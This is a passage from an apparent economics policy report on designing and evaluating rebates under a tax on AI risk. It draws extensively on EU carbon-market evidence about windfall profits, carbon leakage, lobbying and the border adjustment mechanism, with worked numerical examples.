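Fixing the benchmark in advance doesn't solve this. With a rebate of $1 million per unit of output, the larger developer would break even and the smaller one would still lose $900 million. How the law measures output matters more. The table shows how three measures would divide the same $2 billion.

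| Refund shared by | Larger developer receives | Smaller developer receives | Larger developer's gain after tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units sold | $1,818 million | $182 million | $818 million |
| Revenue, if the smaller developer charges five times as much per unit | $1,333 million | $667 million | $333 million |
| Training compute | $1,000 million | $1,000 million | None |

This strengthens the case for basing the training rebate on domestic compute, because selling the finished model to more people wouldn't increase the developer's rebate.

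### Windfall profits in the EU carbon market

Relief from a charge can turn into profit, as it has in European industry. Suppose a steel mill emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, allowances cost €25 each, and the mill receives a fixed number free. Each tonne of steel uses up allowances that the mill could have sold for €50. If the price of steel rises by three-quarters of that amount, the mill earns an extra €37.50 per tonne even though it paid nothing for the allowances.

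The European Commission (2016) described the result as a transfer of money to energy-intensive industry from consumers or the businesses that buy its products. Power companies were the clearest case. *CO2 cost pass through and windfall profits in the power sector* estimates that they passed on 40% to 100% of carbon costs, which added €3 to €18 per megawatt-hour to the price of electricity. Since 2013 the EU has made most power companies buy their allowances.

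Factories kept their free allowances, and *Additional profits of sectors and firms from the EU ETS 2008-2019* (De Bruyn, Juijn and Schep, 2021) estimates that 15 industries in 19 countries made between €30 billion and just over €50 billion in extra profits. Only €1.6 billion of this came from surplus allowances. Another €3 billion came from using cheap international carbon credits in place of allowances, and the remaining €26 billion to €46 billion came from higher product prices.

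The table gives the estimates for five industries. The lower profit figures are based on the low rate at which earlier research found each industry passes carbon costs on to customers, and the higher figures are based on the average rate.

| Industry | Free allowances minus emissions (million tonnes) | Share of carbon cost passed on | Extra profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron and steel | −88 | 55% to 75% | €11.9 to €16.1 billion |
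| Cement | +251 | 20% to 39% | €7.1 to €10.3 billion |
| Refineries | −171 | 40% to 70% | €5.9 to €11.3 billion |
| Petrochemicals | +39 | 15% to 50% | €2.3 to €4.9 billion |
| Lime | +30 | 0% to 40% | €0.6 to €2.2 billion |

An industry could be short of allowances and still gain. ThyssenKrupp's German steelworks were about €221 million short of allowances, yet the study estimates that they made €0.95 billion to €1.35 billion in extra profit. The company figures are only indicative, because the researchers had to match plants to owners largely by name.

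De Bruyn (2021) acknowledges in *Additional profits from the EU ETS 2008-2019* that companies deny passing on the cost of free allowances and say the research is flawed. The disagreement may be narrower than it sounds, because inefficient producers that have to buy allowances often set the market price, and a more efficient company could sell at that price without deciding to charge for its free allowances. The full report also says that most firms don't pass on the cost intentionally.

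The evidence that prices rose seems good, but the totals are much less reliable. Carbon Market Watch, a campaign group, commissioned the report. Published estimates of the pass-through rate range from 20% to 58% for cement and from 15% to 100% for petrochemicals. The calculation allows for sales lost to imports but leaves out what companies spent on cutting emissions. Oeko-Institut's *Ex-post investigation of cost pass-through in the EU ETS* also found that makers of cement, steel, fuel and fertiliser passed on carbon costs. But CE Delft, the consultancy that produced the 2021 report, worked on that study too, so the two aren't fully independent.

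These profits mostly reflect relief that didn't change with current output. Relief tied to current output gives producers less reason to raise their prices. De Bruyn and colleagues accept that such relief would solve part of the problem, but warn that it would encourage overproduction.

For AI, the EU's experience is therefore mainly a warning about fixed grants, which otherwise look better than an output rebate for the most advanced training. When competition is weak, developers keep part of an output rebate as profit. Under strong competition, a $4.80 rebate would lower the price of AI services by about $4.80. A monopolist with constant costs and straight-line demand would lower its price by $2.40 and keep the other $2.40. Oeko-Institut's *Industry pass-through of ETS-related costs* makes a similar point about carbon: how much a company can pass on depends largely on its market position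 and bargaining power.

A developer that can raise its prices by the full tax without losing customers doesn't need a rebate on inference. But it may still need one on training, because it could train abroad to avoid the tax.

### Writing the rules

In the two-developer example, the choice between units sold and training compute is worth $818 million a year to the larger company. With that much at stake, the company would hire people to argue about definitions, and it would know more about its own business than the officials would.

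The EU carbon market shows how small choices in the rules can add up. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU’s Emissions Trading System* (2020) found several that favoured the companies receiving relief:

- The first benchmarks rested on poor data, which helped some industries receive more free allowances than they needed.
- The Commission studied how far each industry could pass on its costs but never proposed making that part of the test for relief.
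- The industries on the list of those at risk of leakage produce 94% of the EU's industrial emissions, and all of them receive the full benchmark. California and Québec divide industries into high, medium and low risk.
- Legislators added a reserve that could increase the free share of allowances by up to 3 percentage points. Neither the Commission's proposal nor its impact assessment had included it.
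- Plants that burn biomass count towards benchmarks but don't need allowances for the biomass emissions, so they typically receive more than they have to hand in.

The auditors don't show that lobbying caused any of these choices. Some may have been honest mistakes or attempts to keep the system simple. But companies that benefit from a mistake have little reason to report it, and they will defend it once it is law.

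Leading developers could capture a rebate on AI in similar ways. If officials taxed only models on public sale but counted a developer's internal use as output, the developer could collect rebates on untaxed use. If the law required a year of audited records before a developer could receive a rebate, which seems sensible for preventing fraud, a new developer would pay the full tax in its first year while established rivals received rebates. The government could fix this by paying the first year's rebate after the audit.

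The definition of training matters too. Faivre and Cen point out that most AI products involve several layers of training by different companies, so taxing every layer might push smaller firms to use ready-made models without adapting them. That would benefit the developers who sell those models. In Sweden, a ruling on who counted as the user of electricity similarly let Facebook, Google and Amazon keep a tax break that smaller co-location centres lost.

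Attaching conditions to relief doesn't guarantee a better result. Between 2013 and 2018, eight lower-income EU countries gave power companies more than 479 million free allowances to help modernise their plants. According to the European Court of Auditors, most of the money went into refurbishing plants that burned coal or lignite. Power in those countries became cleaner much more slowly than elsewhere. The relief may not have been the cause, since they already depended more on coal, but its conditions allowed investments that kept coal plants running.

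### Threats that officials can't verify

The developer in the relocation test owed $360 million a year on its training and could avoid the tax by moving abroad at an extra cost of $100 million. A rebate of just over $260 million would keep it at home. Moving might cost a second developer with the same tax bill $400 million, so it would stay even without a rebate. Both can announce, at almost no cost, that they are reviewing their plans.

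If officials pay every developer that threatens to relocate, and they think one threat in four is real, they can expect to spend about $1.04 billion for each developer they keep. That could still be worthwhile if the training is very dangerous and supervision abroad is poor. But once one developer gets a rebate by threatening to leave, its rivals have a strong incentive to make the same threat. Developers could also bluff in a survey like the one Martin and colleagues used to rank relocation risk.

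Officials may not be able to tell afterwards whether the relief was needed either. The European Court of Auditors cites a study for the Commission that found no evidence of carbon leakage, along with other studies that credit free allowances for preventing it. If an industry stays, then, the relief may have worked or may have been unnecessary. The auditors also cite an OECD study in which firms in the carbon market did better than comparable firms outside it, which suggests that the relief may have more than covered their costs.

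Signed contracts for foreign sites are better evidence that a developer would relocate than a threat to do so, but if officials required them, developers would sign some just to qualify and might then use the sites. Officials could instead estimate the cost of moving from electricity prices, chip supply and the age of the developer's existing data centres. They would make mistakes, but the developer would have less control over the estimate.

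### Why larger developers might deserve larger rebates

A developer may have a large market share because it offers a better service. In the two-developer example, the larger company's training creates $1 million of expected harm per unit sold, while the smaller company's creates $10 million. If the larger company sold all 1,100 units, the world would need one dangerous training run instead of two. From this point of view, the $818 million transfer rewards the company that gets more benefit from each run.

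This argument is strongest when most of the harm comes from training rather than use, and when the larger developer won its share because customers prefer its model, not because it bundled AI with software they already had to buy. Relying on one developer would also expose the public to that company's mistakes.

Extra relief for small developers could do more damage than a rebate that favours large ones. Suppose a small developer has a risk intensity of 1.4 and a large one has 0.6. Each unit of sales that moves from the large developer to the small one adds 0.8 units of risk, or $8 of harm at the usual rate of $10 per unit. Small size is a poor guide to risk, since a small company might specialise in harmless tools or cut corners to catch up. The government should therefore base relief on measured risk and use size only to decide who can skip expensive tests.

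Small developers do need some help paying for those tests. Faivre and Cen argue that taxes burden small firms less than most AI regulation would, because every firm already files taxes. But this is less true of a tax on measured risk. A $3 million assessment costs $3 per unit for a developer that sells 1 million units and $30 per unit for one that sells 100,000.

A generous rebate may also be necessary to pass the tax. Coria and Mohlin (2017) describe refunds to the regulated industry as a possible way to make emission taxes more politically feasible, and Fischer notes that observers credited refunding with making Sweden's high charge acceptable to industry. If a government has to make a concession, overpaying through a fixed benchmark is better than granting an exemption, because it preserves the reward for safety.

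### Safeguards and their costs

Setting the benchmark in advance, so that the developer can't influence it, restores the 40% developer's full reward. Fischer prefers a fixed rebate for this reason when firms have large market shares. But payments may then exceed tax receipts, and the benchmark may become outdated. If officials reset it each year to last year's industry average, the developer can influence it again, with a one-year delay. A 40% developer that discounts future money at 8% a year would then get a reward of about $6.30, still too little to make the safety measure worth buying.

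Officials could instead base each developer's rebate on the average risk intensity of its rivals, so that its own risk intensity wouldn't affect its rebate. But this would discourage developers from sharing safety research. If a developer published a method that cut its rivals' risk intensity from 1.0 to 0.6, its rebate would fall by $4 per unit. Basing the rebate on a value fixed for several years avoids that, provided developers don't expect officials to lower the value as soon as the industry improves.

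A cap could limit each developer's rebate to the tax it owes. In the two-developer example, this would stop the larger company making $818 million from the scheme, but the smaller company would still lose as much as before. The cap could also weaken the incentive for safety. With an $8 rebate, a developer that skips the $3 safety measure owes a net $2 per unit. If it adopts the measure, its tax falls to $6, the cap cuts its rebate to $6, and it owes nothing. It would therefore have no financial reason to adopt the measure, since it would spend $3 to save $2.

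A taper based on output avoids that problem. Suppose the government pays $4.80 on each of the first 200,000 units and $2.40 on each unit after that. A developer with 400,000 units would receive $1.44 million instead of $1.92 million. But it would receive only half the usual rebate for keeping its next unit of work at home, and the largest developers may be the ones most able to move that work. It could also recover the missing $480,000 by splitting into two equal companies, unless the law treated companies with the same owner as one. A taper also conflicts with the theoretical finding in *Emission Taxes and the Design of Refunding Schemes* (2000) that a refund rule meant to work in all cases has to be linear in market share.

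A fixed dollar ceiling is simpler, and it would limit the cost of the rebate if token prices collapsed or a developer grew unexpectedly fast. But once rebates reached the ceiling, extra domestic work would earn none.

**Published allocations.** Outsiders could estimate windfall profits in the EU because a public register shows each plant's emissions and free allowances. The records on international credits were less complete. De Bruyn had public figures on their use for 2008 to 2012, but for 2013 to 2019 he had to assume that companies used as many as the rules allowed. About €2.3 billion of the €3 billion estimate for these credits depends on that assumption.

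An AI register should list each developer's tax, measured risk, output and rebate, grouped by ultimate owner. This could expose commercial secrets. Rivals, or a hostile government, might infer from a sudden rise in training compute that a major new model was on the way. Publishing a year late would reduce that danger, but it would also delay journalists and researchers in finding mistakes.

A government could require a developer to repay recent rebates if it moves its training abroad. The developer in the relocation test receives $288 million a year and pays $72 million in tax after the rebate. If a cheaper foreign site cut the extra cost of training abroad from $100 million to $40 million a year, the developer would save $32 million a year by leaving. Repaying two years of rebates, or $576 million, would cancel 18 years of those savings.

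The rule should apply in proportion to the work that leaves, or a developer could keep a token training site at home and repay nothing. It wouldn't show whether a threat to leave was real, because a developer that never meant to leave would readily accept it. It might also deter companies from starting to train in the country, because leaving would be harder if power became scarce. A bankrupt developer couldn't repay, so the government could hold back a fifth of each payment for three years as security. At 8% interest, the delay would cost this developer about $12 million for each year's rebate.

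**An expiry date.** Relief meant to be temporary tends to last. Free allowances are transitional under EU law, yet the European Court of Auditors found that they would still make up more than 40% of all allowances from 2021 to 2030. The EU's border charge on carbon is meant to replace them gradually from 2026. In January 2026, *Europe’s emissions trading system is an ally, not an enemy*, from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, described lobbying by carbon-intensive industries and some governments to weaken parts of the system. Bruegel wants any extension of free allowances to depend on real investment in cutting emissions.

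An expiry date would require developers to argue for renewing their relief, rather than officials to argue for ending it. But it would also give the relief less influence over where developers build. At an 8% discount rate, a rebate that lasts five years is worth 47% as much as one that lasts the 15-year life of a data centre. Guaranteeing the full 15 years to sites that open before the deadline would fix this for companies already building, but newcomers would have to compete with them without a rebate.

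## Checking whether the rebate works and when to end it

A government deciding whether to renew a rebate has to know what developers would have done without it. Nobody can observe that directly, because every eligible developer receives the rebate once it starts.

### Three situations to compare

An evaluator needs figures for home and foreign activity with no tax, with the tax alone, and with both the tax and the rebate. The table extends the earlier example, with a tax of $10 per unit of risk, a rebate of $4.80 per unit of output and a replacement rate of 0.4. It assumes the tax alone would cut home output from 1 million units to 700,000, and each dollar of the per-unit rebate would bring back 50,000 units.

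| | No tax | Tax alone | Tax and rebate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home output (units) | 1,000,000 | 700,000 | 940,000 |
| Home risk intensity | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Foreign output (units) | 1,000,000 | 1,120,000 | 1,024,000 |
| Foreign risk intensity | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Home risk | 1,000,000 | 420,000 | 564,000 |
| Foreign risk | 1,200,000 | 1,344,000 | 1,228,800 |
| World risk | 2,200,000 | 1,764,000 | 1,792,800 |

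The rise in foreign risk offsets about 25% of the fall at home under the tax alone and 7% with the rebate.

Only the scenario in the last column actually happens. Records from before the tax can stand in for the first column, but there are no records for the middle one. Suppose officials see home output fall by only 6% after the tax and rebate begin. The rebate may have kept 240,000 units at home, or developers might have produced 940,000 units under the tax alone, in which case the government is paying out $4.5 million a year without preventing any relocation. Officials would see the same figures in both cases, so finding little relocation doesn't prove that the rebate worked.

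The evaluator also has to decide what counts as success. World risk is 28,800 units higher with the rebate than with the tax alone, because each extra unit of home output adds 0.6 units of risk and prevents only 0.48 abroad. That is $288,000 of extra harm, but the extra output is valuable enough to leave the world $576,000 better off, as calculated earlier. A government that cared only about reducing risk would reject this rebate and pay one only where extra home output prevents more risk abroad than it creates.

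### Studies of the EU carbon market

The EU began charging for carbon in 2005, and three of the main studies of whether this caused leakage found no evidence of it. One examined trade between countries, another examined emissions within multinational companies, and the third examined the records of French factories.

Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, tested whether European customers were switching to untaxed foreign producers, which should have raised imports of carbon-intensive goods. They calculated both the value of traded goods and the carbon emitted in making them, and found no evidence of leakage using any of four measures of how strict the policy was. Carbon costs differed enough between industries for a strong effect to show up. Their preliminary results, in *Has the European Emissions Trading System Induced Carbon Leakage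 in European Manufacturing?*, put these costs at anywhere from 0.1% to 50% of a product's price.

A multinational can shift production more easily than most firms because it already has factories abroad. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) followed 1,122 multinationals from 2007 to 2014, including 261 with plants in the carbon market. The data came from the Carbon Disclosure Project, a non-profit that asks listed companies to report their emissions by region. If regulated companies had moved production out of Europe, Europe's share of their emissions should have fallen faster than at the other companies, but it didn't. Their European emissions fell by about 9% relative to the others, with no significant rise elsewhere.

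The estimates were precise enough to rule out leakage above about 14% of the reductions. In the AI example, a study that precise could rule out the 25% leakage caused by the tax alone, but it couldn't distinguish the 7% under the rebate from zero. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues also measured only shifts within companies, so a study like theirs would miss leakage between companies, such as the emissions that move when a European steelmaker loses an order to an Indian rival.

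The French study, *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* (Colmer, Martin and colleagues, 2024), has the best data. It uses official records on manufacturers' fuel use, trade and accounts from 1996 to 2012. It pairs 149 regulated firms with similar unregulated firms in the same industry and compares how the two firms in each pair changed after 2000. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any trend that affects both firms equally.

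| Change at regulated firms relative to their pairs | 2005–2007 | 2008–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon emissions | −14% | −16% |
| Value added | −5% (not significant) | +10% (not significant) |
| Employment | 0% (not significant) | +5% (not significant) |
| Capital stock | +8% (weakly significant) | +11% (weakly significant) |

The firms seem to have cut emissions by investing in cleaner equipment, not by producing less or buying carbon-intensive parts from abroad. Imports rose by a statistically insignificant 4.5% in the second period. Colmer and colleagues calculate that even an increase at the top of the margin of error could explain only about a tenth of the fall in emissions per euro of value added.

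But "no detectable effect" doesn't rule out a fairly large one. The margin of error on value added includes a loss of nearly 20% in the first period and about 6% in the second. The pairs also weren't very close, since the regulated firms typically emitted about two and a half times as much as their partners. Requiring closer matches removed almost half the sample, and none of the estimated effects was then statistically significant.

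Some other studies did find movement abroad. According to Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, research on Italian firms found that the carbon market slightly increased the number of new foreign subsidiaries and had a larger effect on production at foreign subsidiaries. German multinationals also invested more abroad, but the effect came from a small group with less capital tied up in factories. An average across hundreds of firms can hide a few unusually mobile ones, and in AI a few such firms could account for most of the industry.

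### Free allowances and low prices

These results come from a carbon price combined with relief, the last column of the earlier table. CE Delft (2021) reports that by the end of 2009 about 60% of industrial sectors, accounting for 95% of emissions, met the criteria for free allowances. That left researchers few industries paying the full price from which to estimate what would have happened without relief.

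Colmer and colleagues don't try to separate the effect of the free allowances from that of the carbon price. They argue that how a government hands out allowances shouldn't change what a firm does at the margin, and say they had no credible way to test for an effect. Their argument works for the decision to burn one more tonne of coal but is weaker for the decision to keep a plant open, because an owner who would lose the free allowances by closing has a reason to stay.

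Dechezleprêtre and colleagues suggest that they may have found no leakage because the free permits prevented it or because the carbon price was too low to cause any. The price fell from €24 a tonne in 2008 to €4 in 2013, and they found no convincing sign that companies moved more emissions abroad when it was higher. But we can't infer much from this about a price of €80, which is well outside the range they observed.

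More recent data should be more informative, because carbon prices have risen sharply since 2018 and free allocation has fallen. Hagendorn, Hattemer and Kalantzis (2024), in *A positive trade-off*, study manufacturing in the trading phase that began in 2021, when an industry's free allowances depend on its official leakage status. An industry that scores 0.21 on the EU's leakage indicator, just above the cutoff, gets the full benchmark, while one that scores 0.19 may get much less, although the two are almost equally exposed. If production moved abroad only from the second industry, the relief probably kept the first from moving. This comparison would still be weak evidence about steel, which scores far above the cutoff, and it is less reliable because some industries just below the cutoff can apply for the higher status.

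### Collecting data before the tax

An evaluation of the AI rebate should start before the government announces the tax, because developers might react to the announcement. They could rush to finish a training run before the tax applied, or sign a contract for a foreign site the week after the announcement. In their study of carbon trading, Colmer and colleagues chose 2000 as their base year because businesses could already see the outline of the policy in 2001, although French manufacturers didn't react to the announcement. They had fuel records going back nine years before trading began, which most countries lacked.

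For each large training run, the records should show where the computers were, how much computing they did and how the finished model scored on risk tests. For inference, they should show where the servers and customers were. Officials also need a list of the sites and power contracts that developers have committed to. Such gaps are hard to fill later, as Sweden's case shows: it cut its data-centre tax without first collecting site-level figures.

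The foreign half of the comparison is harder to measure. A government can make worldwide reporting a condition of the rebate, which would show whether a developer was moving its own work. Company reports can be reasonably accurate when someone can check them. For example, the emissions that multinationals reported to the Carbon Disclosure Project had a correlation of 0.88 with independently verified figures for their European plants. But a government can't make foreign rivals report anything, so officials would have to rely on rough estimates from chip shipments, power capacity and surveys of home customers.

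Because AI is growing quickly, the evaluator should compare shares of activity, not totals. Suppose a developer did 80 of its 100 units of training computing at home before the tax, and does 240 of 400 afterwards. Its home computing has tripled, but its home share has fallen from 80% to 60%. If untaxed developers' home share fell from 80% to 65% over the same period, perhaps because power was scarce, the tax explains only the other 5 percentage points of the fall, or 20 of the 400 units.

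### Creating a comparison group

The EU carbon market created comparison groups partly by accident, because it covers combustion plants of 20 megawatts or more and applies that threshold to each plant rather than to the firm's total. In an example from Colmer and colleagues, a firm with plants of 25 and 5 megawatts falls under the scheme, but a firm with two 15-megawatt plants doesn't, even though both have 30 megawatts in total.

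A tax on AI risk could use a similar threshold, such as the size of a developer's largest training run. Evaluators could then compare developers just above the threshold with those just below it. Developers might shrink or split their runs to stay below the threshold, so for at least the first few years, the government should base existing developers' tax status on the runs they finished before the announcement.

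Comparing developers on either side of a threshold shows the combined effect of the tax and rebate. To isolate the rebate, the government could randomly choose half of the mid-sized developers to receive it from the first year and make the rest wait until the second. The waiting developers would face the tax alone during the first year. But they might stay only because they expected the rebate soon, so the test would probably understate the rebate's effect.

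Competition between the two groups would cause the opposite error. Suppose the rebate lets its recipients take 50,000 units of business from the developers that are still waiting, and none of that business would have gone abroad. Recipients' output rises by 50,000 units and the others' falls by the same amount, which creates a gap of 100,000 units even though the rebate has kept nothing in the country. Comparing where developers train their models, instead of how much they sell, would reduce this problem.

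Neither method would work for the leading developers, because there are too few of them. If the government drew lots to pay two out of four, it could pick only six different pairs. Even if both recipients kept more training at home than both of the others, chance alone would produce that result one time in six. With eight developers, four of them paid, chance would produce the equivalent result one time in 70.

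For the leading developers, officials would have to examine individual decisions. A developer choosing a site for a large data centre compares power, chips, taxes and construction time. The government could require it to share those calculations in confidence. If the foreign site would have been cheaper without the rebate but more expensive with it, the rebate probably affected the choice. Developers would learn to write these documents with officials in mind, so calculations made before the tax are the most trustworthy.

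### Patterns that should cause concern

Before they see the data, officials should decide which results would lead them to change the rebate. Otherwise developers will argue that any result justifies a larger rebate.

| Indicator | What to record | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Training location | Home share of each developer's worldwide training computing, plus contracts for new sites | The home share falls faster than at comparable untaxed developers |
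| Inference location | Location of the servers used by home customers, plus foreign developers' share of home sales | Customers leave the most heavily taxed services for foreign ones |
| Risk intensity | Independent test results, the success rate of attacks on safeguards, and incidents | Recipients improve more slowly than taxed developers without a rebate, or test scores improve but incidents don't |
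| Payments per firm | Tax, rebate and the home work that the rebate kept from leaving | Payments grow, but recipients are no more likely to stay than other developers |

If training is leaving, the right response depends on why. A larger rebate won't help a developer that moved because it couldn't get electricity. If the home developer's worldwide training shrinks while a foreign rival's grows, the work is leaking even though nobody has moved a data centre.

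Changing the size of the rebate is also the wrong response to weak safety incentives, because its size doesn't affect those incentives when the benchmark is fixed. If recipients stop improving, officials should look for a flaw in the formula. Developers may expect the benchmark to fall as soon as they become safer, or they may have found a way to pass the tests that is cheaper than improving safety.

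Overpayment is the hardest to judge, because a rebate on all output also pays for work that would have stayed anyway. In the example, that is 700,000 of the 940,000 units, or 74%. Programmes that pay companies to cut emissions face the same difficulty. *General Equilibrium Effects of Carbon Offsets* (Globus-Harris and Karney, 2026) cites research finding that at least 52% of a group of Indian wind projects would have gone ahead without the carbon payments they received.

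The cost per unit kept at home is a more useful figure. The government pays $4.5 million to keep 240,000 units, or $18.80 each. If an evaluation found that the rebate kept only 60,000 units, the cost would be about $75 each.

### The EU's replacement of free allowances

The EU is now withdrawing relief from some of its most exposed industries. Between 2026 and 2034 it is due to replace their free allowances with the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, a charge on imports. The mechanism covers aluminium, cement, electricity, fertilisers, hydrogen, and iron and steel (Ambec, Esposito and Pacelli, 2024, *The Economics of Carbon Leakage Mitigation Policies*). Importers have had to report emissions since October 2023. They must now buy certificates for those emissions at a price that follows the EU's allowance auctions (Walczak, Huremović and Rungi, 2025, *The Network Effects of the EU Carbon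 Border Adjustment Mechanism*).

EU legislators set the timetable in 2023. The table applies it to a cement plant that emits 0.689 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of clinker, assuming the benchmark stays at its current 0.656 and the carbon price stays at €80 a tonne.

| Year | Share of free allowances remaining | Carbon cost per tonne of clinker |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 97.5% | €4 |
| 2027 | 95% | €5 |
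| 2028 | 90% | €8 |
| 2029 | 77.5% | €14 |
| 2030 | 51.5% | €28 |
| 2031 | 39% | €35 |
| 2032 | 26.5% | €41 |
| 2033 | 14% | €48 |
| 2034 | 0% | €55 |

Most of the cost comes late, because the plant loses less than a quarter of its free allowances in the first four years and then another quarter in 2030 alone. This schedule gives the plant time to invest in cleaner equipment, but also gives the industry time to lobby for a delay. The Commission's 2026 proposal to raise the benchmarks for heat and fuel would already increase free allowances.

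Exports are the main point of dispute. The border charge protects the cement maker from untaxed imports at home, but it does nothing for clinker sold abroad. By 2034 the plant's exports would bear a carbon cost of €55 a tonne, while its rivals in foreign markets might pay nothing. Ambec and colleagues favour keeping free allowances for exports only. In their model of cement and steel, this helped exports more than free allowances on all output did, and European customers still paid the full carbon price. The main objection is that World Trade Organization rules prohibit subsidies that depend on exports, and refunding a carbon cost might count as one. The charge on imports is also legally contested, because the same product can face a different charge depending on where it was made.

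The transition can also cause leakage if officials cut the border charge by the same percentage as the domestic carbon bill. Suppose a European producer emits 1 tonne of carbon dioxide per tonne of product and a foreign one emits 2. At €80 per tonne of carbon dioxide, they owe €80 and €160 per tonne of product. If the EU gives away half the allowances and halves the border charge, the European producer saves €40 and the dirtier foreign one saves €80. Ambec and colleagues find that free allowances increase leakage under such a rule, and they read EU law as applying it during the transition years. Cutting both bills by the same €40 would avoid the problem.

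A border charge can also miss emissions further up the supply chain. In simulations by Walczak and colleagues, extending the charge to every industry in the carbon market cut the emissions in Europe's direct imports by 8.84%, but the cut was only 5.19% once they counted the inputs used to make those imports. A charge on foreign AI would have a similar gap if it covered models sold to domestic customers but missed foreign software that contains an untaxed model.

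Exports are the most useful part of the EU's experiment for evaluators. In the home market, the EU withdraws free allowances as it phases in the border charge, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate. The border charge doesn't apply to exports, so for them only the free allowances change. If clinker exports drop sharply in 2030 while home sales hold steady, the free allowances were probably supporting exports.

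### When to reduce the rebate on AI

The best rebate falls when foreign developers start to pay for their own risk. If they pay a net tax of *t_f* per unit of output, after any rebate from their own government, the earlier formula becomes:

**b∗ = λ × (D × r_f − t_f)**

The table starts from the values used earlier.

| Change abroad | Replacement rate | Foreign harm per unit | Net foreign tax per unit | Best rebate |
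|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | $12 | $0 | $4.80 |
| The foreign government taxes half the harm | 0.4 | $12 | $6 | $2.40 |
| It taxes all the harm but pays a $4.80 rebate | 0.4 | $12 | $7.20 | $1.92 |
| It taxes all the harm and pays no rebate | 0.4 | $12 | $12 | $0 |
| Foreign developers halve their risk intensity | 0.4 | $6 | $0 | $2.40 |
| The replacement rate halves | 0.2 | $12 | $0 | $2.40 |

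A matching tax abroad therefore isn't enough to justify ending the rebate if the foreign government also pays one. But two governments that tax the full harm could wind down their rebates together. If both start at $4.80 and the replacement rate is 0.4 in each direction, each government's best response to the other's rebate is $1.92, then 77 cents, then 31 cents, continuing towards zero. Each government would have to trust the other's risk measurements, and developers in both countries would dislike the idea.

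A charge on foreign developers could also replace the rebate, as the EU's border charge is replacing free carbon allowances. Ambec and colleagues conclude that all allowances should be free if there is no border charge. If there is one and the carbon price covers the full harm, they conclude that none should be free, except where cleaner home producers are exporting. The first result looks more generous than the formula above because it assumes that foreign producers can supply any amount at the same cost, so they replace every unit lost at home and the replacement rate is 1. The replacement rate for AI is probably lower, which justifies only a smaller rebate.

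A government could measure the replacement rate by cutting the rebate slightly. Suppose it cuts the rebate by $1, and home output falls by 50,000 units while foreign output rises by 10,000 more than it otherwise would have. The replacement rate is then 0.2. Any real estimate would be very uncertain, with a range of perhaps 0.1 to 0.35, which implies a rebate of between $1.20 and $4.20. The whole range is below $4.80, so some reduction is justified, but the cautious choice is to cut the rebate only to $4.20 until there is better evidence.

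Caution is sensible because relocation can reinforce itself. In the theoretical model in Martiradonna (2026), *Climate Cooperation and Spatial Industrial Relocation*, factories attract other factories by bringing suppliers, skilled workers and infrastructure. Small differences between places may fade or may grow into lasting concentrations of industry. The accompanying European data show only that regions with more industry emit more. AI could plausibly follow the same path, since a country that wins one large training site may build the power lines and train the engineers that attract the next one.

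The effects of a cut would also take time to appear, since a developer that has just finished a data centre at home will keep using it whatever happens to the rebate. Officials should wait until the main developers have chosen their next sites before cutting again. If contracts for foreign sites start to rise faster among rebate recipients than among untaxed developers, officials should pause the cuts, because by the time training moves abroad, the data centres there will already be built.
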